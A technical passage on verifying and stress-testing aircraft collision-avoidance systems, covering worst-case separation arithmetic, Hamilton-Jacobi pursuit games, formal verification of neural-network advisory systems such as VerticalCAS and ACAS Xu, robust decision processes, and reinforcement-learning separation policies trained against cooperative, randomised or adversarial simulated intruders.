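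Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from passing, and the ownship receives a "climb" advisory. Its pilot responds after five seconds, the delay assumed in TCAS II, and then accelerates upwards at 8 ft/s², about a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft per second). The acceleration takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 ft. The remaining 16.9 seconds gain 422 ft, so the ownship ends up 461 ft higher.

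The most dangerous intruder climbs along with the ownship. The ownship needs 100 ft of separation to avoid an NMAC, so the intruder must gain no more than 361 ft in the 25 seconds. If the intruder reaches its climb rate instantly, the limit is 14.4 ft per second, or about 870 ft per minute. If it accelerates at 8 ft/s² instead, the limit rises to about 900 ft per minute.

The guarantee fails if the intruder can climb faster than this, because it has to cover every manoeuvre within the intruder's limits. An intruder climbing at 1,500 ft per minute from the start would pass harmlessly, 164 ft above the ownship, but the same intruder could climb more slowly and collide with it.

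The same calculation works for other warning times. If the intruder's maximum vertical speed is $v$ ft per second and $T$ seconds remain, the ownship is safe when

$$(25 - v)\,T \ge 264$$

The 264 ft consists of 125 ft lost while the pilot responds, 39 ft lost while the aircraft accelerates, and the 100 ft that defines an NMAC. If the intruder starts at a different height, the ownship moves away from it, and the initial height difference must be at least $264 + (v - 25)\,T$ ft.

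| Intruder's maximum vertical speed | Warning needed from the same altitude | Initial height difference needed with 40 s left |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft/min | 16 s | none |
| 1,000 ft/min | 32 s | none |
| 1,200 ft/min | 53 s | 64 ft |
| 1,500 ft/min | no warning is long enough | 264 ft |
| 2,500 ft/min | no warning is long enough | 931 ft |

At Überlingen, the two aircraft received their advisories 36 seconds before the collision. By this formula, that is enough time to avoid an intruder that changes height at up to about 1,060 ft per minute, but the Tupolev descended at around 2,000 ft per minute.

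The last row of the table shows how worst-case design can produce unnecessary alerts. Eastbound and westbound airliners routinely pass 1,000 ft apart vertically. If the designer assumes that an intruder might suddenly descend at 2,500 ft per minute, an ownship limited to 1,500 ft per minute has to start moving away from level traffic 931 ft above it when that traffic is still 40 seconds away. At 45 seconds, the required vertical separation is more than 1,000 ft, so the ownship would have to move away from correctly separated traffic.

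### The pursuit game

In the vertical example, the ownship chooses one manoeuvre and keeps to it. Real aircraft can also turn and respond to each other. Mathematicians treat this as a pursuit game, in which the intruder tries to cause a collision and the ownship tries to prevent it. The game can be used even when the real intruder isn't hostile. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020), for example, treats an ordinary human driver as the pursuer of a robot car.

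A reachable set contains every state that two aircraft can reach from a starting state under their allowed behaviour. In a pursuit game, the calculation usually runs backwards from the collision. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the intruder can force a collision within a given time, however well the ownship responds. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, gives an example in which the aircraft lose if they come within five miles of each other, the separation distance it cites for en-route traffic. *Hamilton--Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the same definition to satellites.

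The rules must also state what each player knows. In the usual version, the intruder sees what the ownship is doing now but not what it will do next, so it can't respond differently to two ownship manoeuvres until they differ. According to a note by the CMU Intent Lab, this can give the intruder a slight advantage, which makes the set of unsafe states slightly larger.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the set can be found by solving a partial differential equation. Their standard example has two aircraft at the same height with constant speeds $v_a$ (ownship) and $v_b$ (intruder). Let $x_1$ be the intruder's distance ahead of the ownship, $x_2$ its distance to the left and $x_3$ its heading relative to the ownship's. If the ownship turns at rate $a$ and the intruder at rate $b$,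 then

$$\dot x_1 = -v_a + v_b\cos x_3 + a\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = v_b \sin x_3 - a\,x_1, \qquad \dot x_3 = b - a$$

The terms $a\,x_2$ and $a\,x_1$ appear because the intruder's position is measured from the ownship's nose, so it changes when the ownship turns. The only limits on the players are their maximum turn rates.

The calculation starts with a function that is negative when the aircraft are closer than a collision distance $d$, and positive otherwise:

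$$V(x, 0) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - d$$

It then works backwards in time, from $t = 0$ to $t = -T$, by solving

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\left[0,\; \max_a \min_b \nabla V \cdot f(x, a, b)\right] = 0$$

Here $f$ is the motion given by the three equations above, and $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the aircraft move. The ownship turns to maximize this rate, and the intruder turns to minimize it. The backward reachable set is the set of states where $V$ is zero or less at the end of the calculation.

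The "min" with zero keeps $V$ from rising as the calculation goes back in time, so a state that has become unsafe stays unsafe. Without it, a path that entered the collision circle and left it before time ran out would count as safe. Mitchell (2007) describes the "min" as a modification that stops paths from passing through the collision set.

In this example $a$ and $b$ appear in separate terms, so it makes no difference whether the intruder sees the ownship's current turn. Each player's best choice is usually to turn as hard as possible one way or the other. The solution gives the direction, so it also provides an avoidance controller. The ownship may fly freely outside the set, but at the edge it must make the turn that the solution gives.

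A computer solves the equation on a grid, and each added variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 values for each of the three variables, the grid has a million points. Adding the height difference and both vertical speeds raises the total to a trillion.

The two-aircraft game is also an old benchmark. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) traces it to a 1972 analysis by Merz of two cars with similar speeds and turning circles, and its solution agrees with the standard results. The boundary of the unsafe region in this game is closed, so a pursuer that starts outside it can't force a capture. The ownship can therefore avoid an intruder that matches its performance if it starts far enough away and always makes the best turn without delay.

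To be useful, an aircraft must also reach its destination. In the livelock simulations, the aircraft stayed apart but never got past each other. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) covers games in which a player must reach a target while staying within safe limits. Livelock would count as a failure in such a game if the aircraft had to arrive by a fixed time.

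### Following a network through a whole encounter

The pursuit game gives the best possible avoidance controller, but a designer who already has a neural network needs to know whether that network is good enough. Reluplex can prove what a network will advise at a single moment, but an encounter contains dozens of advisories, each of which changes the situation in which the next is issued.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined such proofs with a model of how the aircraft move. They built VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, the open-source systems that the DLR team later used for its Safety Nets. For VerticalCAS, their method was as follows:

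1. Divide the possible situations into 653,600 small cells, each covering a range of heights, ownship vertical speeds and times to loss of horizontal separation.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool called ReluVal to list every advisory that the networks could give anywhere inside it.
3. Start with all the cells at 40 seconds. Apply every listed advisory with every permitted acceleration, and mark all the cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
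4. Repeat from the marked cells until one of them contains an NMAC, or until the marked cells stop changing.

If the marked cells stop changing and none contains an NMAC, the networks are safe from every starting state as long as the assumptions hold. For VerticalCAS, this happened 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. The calculation has to continue past the loss of separation because the two aircraft might be flying in the same direction at the same speed and stay close horizontally.

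The method overestimates what can happen. If a network advises a climb in one corner of a cell and a descent in another, the calculation treats both as possible throughout the cell. A proof of safety is therefore valid, but a failed proof doesn't show that the network is dangerous.

Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that a pilot who receives a "climb" or "descend" advisory accelerates at 12.2 ft/s², and then allowed the acceleration to vary by larger and larger amounts:

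| Permitted variation in acceleration | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

An acceleration of 12.2 ft/s² is about 0.38 g, much more than the 0.25 g that TCAS II expects from pilots. The range of accelerations includes 0.25 g only once the permitted variation reaches about 4.2 ft/s². At a variation of 5 ft/s², the proof is within one foot of failing.

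All of this variation is in the ownship. The intruder in the VerticalCAS proof always flies level, although the networks were trained on a table that allowed it to accelerate at up to an eighth of gravity. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that a worst-case proof needs narrower limits than a probability model because the proof fails if an NMAC is possible, however unlikely.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs also assume that the pilot responds at once. When they allowed a delay of up to three seconds, many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) became possible, even with no variation in acceleration. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder's height and the network reverses its advisory to a climb, but by then the pilot may be following the old advisory to descend.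 The proof succeeded after they added a rule against reversing more than once. The three-second delay is still shorter than the five seconds that TCAS II allows for the first response.

### Intruders that turn

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, compared with 5.5 hours for VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 ft apart if the intruder flew straight and both aircraft held constant speeds, 200 ft per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. But the proof failed when they allowed even slight variation in the turn rates.

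They then trained new networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks alerted more often, and the proof now held for intruders that turned at up to 0.2° per second. At that rate a full circle takes half an hour. A standard turn for aircraft flying on instruments is 3° per second, so the proof covers an intruder that drifts off course but not one that makes a normal turn.

Three further results show how much the proof depends on its assumptions:

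- When both aircraft had the same speed, the researchers couldn't prove safety. They say that the method can't in general guarantee it against an intruder with at least as much control as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase it. In their equal-speed test, overestimation also let the intruder get closer than it really could.
- When the measured position could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, the verification took about a hundred times as long and failed. In many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the calculation allowed them to alternate until an NMAC occurred.
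- The proof succeeded if every intruder first appeared outside a circle that extended 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship, but not if the circle extended only 10,000 ft. In a head-on encounter, 11,600 ft is about 30 seconds of warning.

The last result could be useful to an engineer choosing a sensor, because it turns a claim about safety into a required detection range.

### Early ACAS Xu networks

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) tested networks trained on real ACAS Xu tables. They objected that Julian and Kochenderfer had checked positions only once per second, so an NMAC between two checks could go unnoticed. Their method encloses the aircraft's whole path between advisories in a series of boxes, then calculates which advisories the network could give from the last box.

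The analysis assumed that both aircraft were at the same height, with the ownship flying at 700 ft per second and the intruder at 600. The ownship detected the intruder at 8,000 ft, and the intruder held its speed and heading. The analysis divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. If the proof failed for a box, the analysis split it into eight smaller ones, up to twice. The computation took 12 days and proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

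The 90.3% figure gives equal weight to every starting position and heading, whereas real traffic favours some of them, so it isn't the percentage of real encounters that are safe. The other 9.7% of starting states are unproved, but may still be safe. They are most common when the intruder approaches from the front left or front right, where the proof covered only about 75% of starting states, against 85 to 100% elsewhere.

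No network could have avoided some of those failures, because the detection range was too short for the aircraft's speeds. In an exact head-on encounter, the aircraft close at 1,300 ft per second and meet after about six seconds. The first advisory takes effect after one second, and the strongest turn is 3° per second, so the ownship has moved only about 490 ft sideways when the aircraft pass, just short of the 500 ft that counts as safe.

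Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to determine whether the early prototype networks were safe. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight. When a proof failed, they refined the calculation until they either proved safety or found a real counterexample. They found encounters in which the original networks failed to prevent a collision.

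Guy Katz and colleagues had verified these same networks with Reluplex one advisory at a time, so the counterexamples don't contradict their proofs. The finding applies to an early research prototype. It doesn't show that the published ACAS Xu standard is unsafe, and it doesn't measure how often such encounters would occur.

### A limit on the probability

A worst-case proof treats a one-in-a-billion NMAC the same as a likely one. The 2021 study by Katz and colleagues, which calculated upper bounds on the probability of an NMAC, avoids this by modeling both aircraft probabilistically. Each second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate up at an eighth of gravity, accelerate down at the same rate, or not accelerate. The ownship responds one second late and, after an advisory, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

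With 40 seconds left, the probability of an NMAC was below 6.05% from every starting state. In the worst case, both aircraft were descending steeply, the ownship at nearly 6,000 ft per minute and the intruder, about 660 ft below it, at about 4,700 ft per minute. If both aircraft started in level flight, the upper bound was 4.73%.

These figures are upper bounds for the most dangerous starting states, not average risks. The bound also depends on the size of the cells. In a simplified version with the intruder's average vertical speed fixed, the first attempt gave a bound of 100%. Dividing the dangerous regions into smaller cells lowered it to 37%, then 3.05%, then 2.68%, with the same networks. The full calculation took about ten days, and Katz and colleagues expect more computing to lower its bound too.

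The intruder's accelerations are again independent from one second to the next, so the model assigns a low probability to ordinary climbs. Six upward accelerations in a row would bring a level intruder to a climb of about 1,450 ft per minute, but the probability of that sequence is only 1 in 729.

### Proofs with symbols instead of cells

The methods above use particular numbers, so each new speed or delay requires another run. A symbolic proof covers all speeds and delays at once, just as the inequality $(25 - v)\,T \ge 264$ applies to every intruder speed and every warning time long enough for the climb to build up.

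Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied this approach to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). A hybrid system combines continuous motion, such as a climb, with separate decisions, such as a new advisory. They worked out formulas for the positions and speeds from which an advisory is safe, and checked the proofs with a program that accepts only valid logical steps. They then compared the formulas with the advisories of an ACAS X version in development at the time and found cases where the two did not match.

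Their intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed this restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. They proved that, under stated conditions, the ownship always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision, but the system must still choose that manoeuvre and the pilot must fly it.

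NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) helps a remote pilot remain well clear of other traffic. It calculates which headings, speeds and altitudes would lead to a conflict and shows them to the pilot as bands to avoid. NASA researchers proved mathematically that its core algorithms calculate these bands correctly. But the algorithms assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, so if it turns, the bands are based on the wrong path until the next update.

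### Several models of the intruder

Between a single probability model and a pure pursuit game, there is a compromise called a robust decision process. As in the robust version of Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's logic, the calculation assumes the worst of several models, which together are called an ambiguity set $U$. If $r$ is the immediate reward and $V(s)$ the value of state $s$, then

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{\theta \in U} \left[ r(s, a; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a; \theta)\, V(s') \right]$$

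Here $\theta$ is one of the models, $P$ gives the probability of each next state under that model, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The equation describes an ordinary decision process if $U$ contains one model, and a pursuit game if $U$ contains every behaviour within the intruder's physical limits.

The middle can be better than either end, as an example shows. Suppose an NMAC has a penalty of 1 and an advisory has a penalty of 0.01. A designer has two models, one in which intruders manoeuvre gently and one in which they manoeuvre abruptly. The table gives the expected penalties, and the last column is for an intruder that can force an NMAC whatever the ownship does.

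| Action | Gentle model | Abrupt model | Worst possible intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.002 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
| Climb | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.01 |

Under the gentle model alone, waiting is better. A robust process that uses both models compares 0.030 with 0.015 and selects the climb. A worst-case calculation selects waiting, because it treats the NMAC as certain either way and waiting avoids the advisory penalty. Worst-case analysis is therefore a poor guide in states where it can't give a guarantee, because a climb there may still prevent most NMACs.

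A fixed set of models can make the controller too cautious, because it keeps preparing for intruders that the evidence has made unlikely. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, let the set shrink during the mission. Their aircraft starts with a short list of possible threats. After each observation, it updates the probability of each threat and removes any whose probability has become very low. If one threat becomes likely enough, the aircraft drops all the others.

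They tested this in a simulated surveillance mission over 12 locations, each with one of three types of threat. The scores are averages over 100 runs:

| Planner | Times exposed to a threat | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the most likely threat | 241 | −7,782 |
| Prepares for all three throughout | 90 | 191 |
| Removes threats as evidence arrives | 39 | 9,861 |

The cautious planner that never updated its list had more than twice as many exposures as the adaptive one, so extra caution didn't make it safer. But the adaptive planner needed about 500 steps to remove most of its uncertainty, even though the type of threat at each location never changed. A collision avoidance system that updates once a second has perhaps 25 to 40 steps, and the intruder can change its behaviour partway through.

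A hostile intruder could also exploit the shrinking list. Suppose the ownship considers three types of intruder equally likely at first. In any second, a steady intruder flies straight with probability 0.95, a manoeuvring one with 0.8 and a hostile one with 0.5. After four seconds of straight flight, the probability that the intruder is hostile is

$$\frac{0.5^4}{0.95^4 + 0.8^4 + 0.5^4} \approx 4.9\%$$

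If the ownship removes every intruder type whose probability falls below 5%, it stops preparing for a hostile intruder once the hostile type falls below that threshold. In Choi and Li's method a removed type never returns, so a hostile pilot would only have to fly straight for four seconds to be ruled out permanently. Choi and Li state that the aircraft's average result is at least as good as predicted while the true type is still on the list, and that the probability of this failing is the probability that the true type has been removed.

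### How narrow the limits can be

The main objection to worst-case design is that it alerts too often, and the evidence supports this. HorizontalCAS could tolerate a turning intruder only after Julian and Kochenderfer made it alert more readily. The robust version of Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's logic also issued more advisories than the ordinary one. Extra alerts also create safety risks. Katz and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that nuisance alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system, and all of these proofs assume that pilots follow the advisories.

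The usual reply is that evidence about the intruder can narrow the limits. If the intruder reports that it is a light aircraft with a maximum climb rate of 700 ft per minute, a designer can use that figure instead of 2,500 ft per minute. In the vertical example, this restores the guarantee with 25 seconds' warning. If the report is true, the guarantee holds whatever the pilot intends. However, a non-cooperative intruder sends no such report, and a hostile intruder could send a false one.

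Airliners' performance limits are too wide to help much, so the designer has to narrow them using evidence about behaviour. Suppose 3,000 recorded aircraft, all level 25 seconds before passing another, include none that then climbed or descended faster than 870 ft per minute. By the rule of three, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such aircraft exceed that rate, and the proof covers those that stay within it. The result is useful, but it is no longer a worst-case guarantee. It depends on future intruders resembling the recorded ones, and the rare encounters in which a crew receives conflicting instructions are the least likely to be in the recordings.

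A designer can still combine the two kinds of limit, using the narrow, behavioural one to decide when to issue a first advisory and the wide, physical one to keep checking whether an escape is still possible. In the vertical example, an ownship that climbs at 2,500 ft per minute instead of 1,500 gains about 725 ft in the same 25 seconds. That is enough to stay clear of any intruder limited to 1,500 ft per minute, so a stronger climb may still give a guarantee that an ordinary one can't, if the aircraft can fly it and the pilot responds within five seconds.

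## Policies trained in simulation, and the search for intruders that defeat them

Worst-case design needs limits on the intruder's movement, and the ACAS X tables need a probability for each acceleration. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kinds of assumption. The controller learns by trial and error in simulated encounters, and the assumptions are in the programs that control the simulated intruders.

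### A sector full of learning aircraft

Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained a policy for air taxis and similar aircraft that can hover. It controls only speed. Once a second, each aircraft can speed up or slow down by 5 knots, or hold its speed. The policy works in the layer before collision avoidance, so if speed changes aren't enough, TCAS or ACAS X is meant to call for a climb or descent. Speed changes probably suit that earlier layer better than collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues report that studies found little benefit from them in the last minute before a collision, but that they may help earlier.

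The policy receives the ownship's airspeed and its difference from the desired speed. For each intruder, it also receives the distance, the bearing, the speed towards or away from the ownship, the speed across its path, and whether the two aircraft have already lost separation, which by default means they are within 5 nautical miles of each other. Aziz and Wei assume all of this information is exact.

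The policy is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. It treats each intruder as a separate item and calculates how much weight to give it, so it can handle any number of intruders. Some earlier networks had a fixed number of inputs, so one built for ten aircraft could not accept an eleventh.

Each second, every aircraft receives a reward or a penalty:

| Situation | Reward |
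|---|---|
| No conflict predicted | Positive, and highest at the desired speed |
| Loss of separation predicted | A penalty that grows as the predicted loss gets closer in time |
| Separation already lost | A further penalty that grows as the aircraft get closer |
| NMAC (within 500 ft) | −100, and the aircraft leave the simulation |

Training looks for the policy with the highest average value, over all aircraft, of

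$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at second $t$ and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Later rewards therefore count for less. An NMAC one minute away counts as about −55, and one five minutes away as only about −5.

The training program flies a batch of simulated traffic, then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better results than expected become more probable. Aziz and Wei used a common method called proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy. If $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ is how much better than expected the action turned out, the method maximises the average of

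$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\, A\right)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the policy chose an action 30% of the time and the action worked well, raising its probability above 36% brings no further gain from that batch. A few lucky encounters therefore can't change the policy much.

Such a policy assigns a probability to each action, so it is non-deterministic in the strict sense. By the end of training, these policies were roughly as random as one that picks its most probable action nine times in ten. Engineers can make the finished controller deterministic by having it always take the most probable action.

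The training traffic flew in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, through a circular sector with a radius of 30 nautical miles. Two routes crossed the sector in random directions. Between 1 and 20 aircraft entered at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes, with desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots. The policy trained on about 75 days of simulated traffic.

Aziz and Wei then tested the policy on three layouts not used in training. They tried transformers with one, two and three layers, trained each version three times from different random starting weights, and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. They also tested an earlier design based on attention, the weighting mechanism inside a transformer. The last column gives the total time that aircraft spent too close together, summed over all pairs.

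| Network | NMACs per episode, three merging routes | NMACs per episode, merge followed by a crossing | NMACs per episode, random routes | Seconds of lost separation per episode, random routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1,486 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 1,569 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2,002 |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.009 | 1,654 |

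They prefer the one-layer version, which had few NMACs and the least lost separation overall. But its NMAC counts are too small to rank it against the two-layer version. If each trained copy flew 1,000 episodes per layout, the published averages and spreads would be consistent with about six NMACs in 9,000 episodes. The three-layer version did much worse, although with only three training runs, one bad run could explain much of the difference.

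The random routes were the hardest layout, with about 26 minutes of lost separation per episode even for the one-layer version. In this layout, an aircraft that had lost separation could leave the simulation early if it was able to stop. Aziz and Wei added this rule because some random layouts might otherwise have had no solution except for every aircraft to hover. A real air taxi that stops in mid-air is still an obstacle, so the NMAC figures for this layout may be too low.

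### Intruders that always cooperate

In both training and testing, every intruder ran the same policy as the ownship, with the same exact information. The policy therefore learned the value of each action on the assumption that the other aircraft would also try to avoid a collision.

Suppose an NMAC has a penalty of 1 and slowing down has a penalty of 0.01. In some situation, the probability of an NMAC depends on the intruder as follows:

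| Ownship's action | Intruder gives way | Intruder does not give way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Slow down | 0.05% | 1% |

If every simulated intruder gives way, continuing has an expected penalty of 0.001 and slowing down 0.0105, so the policy learns to continue. When it meets a real intruder that doesn't give way, it still continues, with a 20% chance of an NMAC. Training ten times as long in the same simulator wouldn't correct this, because it would only improve the policy's estimates for intruders that give way.

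Flying a policy on a real aircraft doesn't remove its training assumptions about the intruder either. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes a learned system that plans a path around another aircraft and back to the original route. The system was demonstrated on a full-size Cessna Caravan, but its training assumed perfect knowledge of the position and speed of a single intruder that never changes its plans or reacts to the ownship. A flight can show that a real aircraft can follow the learned path, but it doesn't train the policy on other kinds of intruder.

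### Avoiding the ground

Avoiding the ground is easier to simulate than avoiding an intruder, because terrain doesn't move. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Hurjet, a jet trainer made by Turkish Aerospace. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the policy takes over the ailerons and elevator to steer it away.

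The program uses a digital elevation map to measure the distance to the terrain along a grid of lines ahead of the aircraft, as a laser scanner would, and the policy receives these distances as input. A single line gave too little information for the policy to find an escape route, and a 3 by 5 grid worked better. The final version used a 16 by 16 grid, which an extra part of the network condensed into fewer numbers. Hitting the ground carried a penalty of 250, equal in size to the largest reward the policy could receive. The policy received rewards for level flight only when there was no terrain within ten seconds ahead.

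To find starting points for training, the researchers searched combinations of pitch, roll and heading for ones that would end in a crash. Steps of 6° for pitch and roll, over a range of 90° each, and 1° for heading give about 92,000 combinations at each location. The outcome from each starting point then depends almost entirely on the policy and the aircraft. With an intruder, it also depends on how the intruder maneuvers. If the intruder can choose from just three accelerations each second, a single starting point leads to about 850 billion possible encounters over 25 seconds.

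The evidence is thin even for ground avoidance, which is the easier problem. Sevgili and colleagues conclude that learning significantly improves it, but they support this with graphs and the approval of experts employed by Turkish Aerospace. They give no failure rate and no figures for a conventional system on the same test.

### Changing the simulated traffic

A policy learns from the intruders it encounters, so the obvious remedy is to train it against more kinds of intruder. The four main ways to do this are randomising the traffic, training against an adversary, self-play and mixed populations.

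Randomised traffic is the simplest approach, but its value depends on what is randomised. *Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls its intruders "stochastic" because they get new starting points and headings in each episode. They fly straight within an episode, so the policy never encounters an intruder that turns. The researchers tested the policy on 500 episodes of the same kind. By the rule of three, even no failures in 500 episodes would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6% for intruders that fly straight.

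*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also randomises behaviour. Intruders approach the ownship from directions that match a million encounters drawn from an American encounter model, and they follow an avoidance policy that scores each possible action. The simulator turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}$$

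where $Q(a)$ is the score of action $a$. If a left turn scores 2 and a right turn scores 1, the intruder turns left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time. The learning policy therefore meets intruders that make poor choices, but they are all still trying to avoid it.

Training against an adversary replaces chance with a second policy that tries to make the first one fail. The aim is to find the ownship policy $\pi$ that does best against its worst intruder policy $\sigma$:

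$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma J(\pi, \sigma)$$

Training a policy against an adversarial intruder solves the pursuit game by trial and error instead of on a grid. This approach can handle many more variables, but it loses the grid solution's guarantee, because a policy that beats every adversary found in training could still lose to one that training missed. The designer also has to limit the adversary's performance, because the ownship can't learn anything from an intruder that can force an NMAC from any position.

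*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) applies the idea to false observations in small drones, where satellite navigation signals may be weak or faked by an attacker. The policy chooses its action from the worst false positions within a stated limit, but its reward depends on the true distances, so it has to learn actions that remain safe when its information is wrong.

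An adversary that is a learning network can make training unstable. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a method by Zongo and colleagues that avoids this by calculating the most harmful false observation directly from the policy's estimates of future reward. This also gives a theoretical limit on how much performance can drop. The method protects against errors about where the intruder is, which is a different threat from a hostile drone that reports its position truthfully while chasing the ownship.

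*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) trains an adversarial policy to drive a road vehicle so that it causes collisions, either directly or by making other vehicles collide, and uses the policy to test avoidance systems.

In self-play, the other aircraft run copies of the policy that is still learning. Aziz and Wei's training is a cooperative form of this, which can produce conventions shared only by aircraft that trained together. Suppose two companies train their fleets separately. In the first fleet, the aircraft on the right learns to give way, and in the second, the aircraft on the left does. Each fleet is safe by itself, but when aircraft from different fleets meet, both give way half the time and neither does the other half.

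The game of up or down shows a different weakness in hostile self-play. If the ownship usually goes up, the intruder learns to go up too. The ownship then learns to go down, the intruder follows, and the two can keep switching without settling on the fair coin toss. If engineers freeze the ownship's policy when it always goes down, it will do well against the current intruder but lose every time to one trained afterwards. A fair test therefore requires training a new adversary against the frozen policy.

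A mixed population combines several kinds of intruder in one simulator. In the earlier example, slowing down becomes the better choice once more than 5% of the simulated intruders don't give way. A policy that can recognise such an intruder from its recent movements could do better by slowing down only for that kind. But the designer has to choose the share of each kind, which amounts to choosing an encounter model. If only 4% of the simulated intruders didn't give way, the policy would still learn to continue.

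Mixing can also leave out the most difficult aircraft. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trains drones from different fleets to keep apart by changing speed. It assumes that all of them broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed, so it doesn't cover a drone that broadcasts nothing. An older study came closer to including such aircraft. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022), it placed aircraft that try to avoid others in the same three-dimensional airspace as aircraft that don't, and avoided collisions using a Markov decision process like the one used to compute the ACAS X tables.

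To compare a learned policy with existing systems, engineers need its failure rate against each kind of intruder, which Espindle and colleagues measured for TCAS II. Aziz and Wei's results cover only intruders that cooperate, so they provide little evidence about crews that ignore their advisories or aircraft without avoidance equipment.

Direct comparisons of learned and existing avoidance systems have had mixed results so far. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, acknowledge that earlier learned systems performed worse than existing ones. They tuned theirs with a surrogate optimiser, which fits a fast approximation to the simulations already run and uses it to choose which settings to try next. They conclude that a learned system tuned this way can increase safety. Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026),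 in *Plan-and-Avoid*, used rules rather than a learned method to move traffic out of the way of an aircraft in an emergency. They argue that a learned method would need training on a wide range of encounters and aircraft types and would be difficult to certify.

### Searching for the likeliest NMAC

A designer who can't list every dangerous intruder can have a computer search for them. Adaptive stress testing does this by using reinforcement learning to train a search program to defeat the avoidance system, whose own logic stays fixed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing the system.

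The search controls the disturbances $x_t$, which are the random parts of the simulation. These can include gusts, sensor errors and the pilots' own manoeuvres. A model gives the probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of each disturbance in state $s_t$. Almost any avoidance system fails if an intruder behaves violently enough, so the search looks for the most likely sequence that ends in an NMAC:

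$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \text{ is an NMAC}$$

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying probabilities, so the search uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

| Moment | Reward to the search |
|---|---|
| Each second before the end | $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ |
| The encounter ends in an NMAC | A fixed bonus, or zero |
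| The encounter ends without one | Minus the closest distance between the aircraft |

The last line guides the search toward smaller misses by giving a sequence that missed by 600 ft a better score than one that missed by ten miles.

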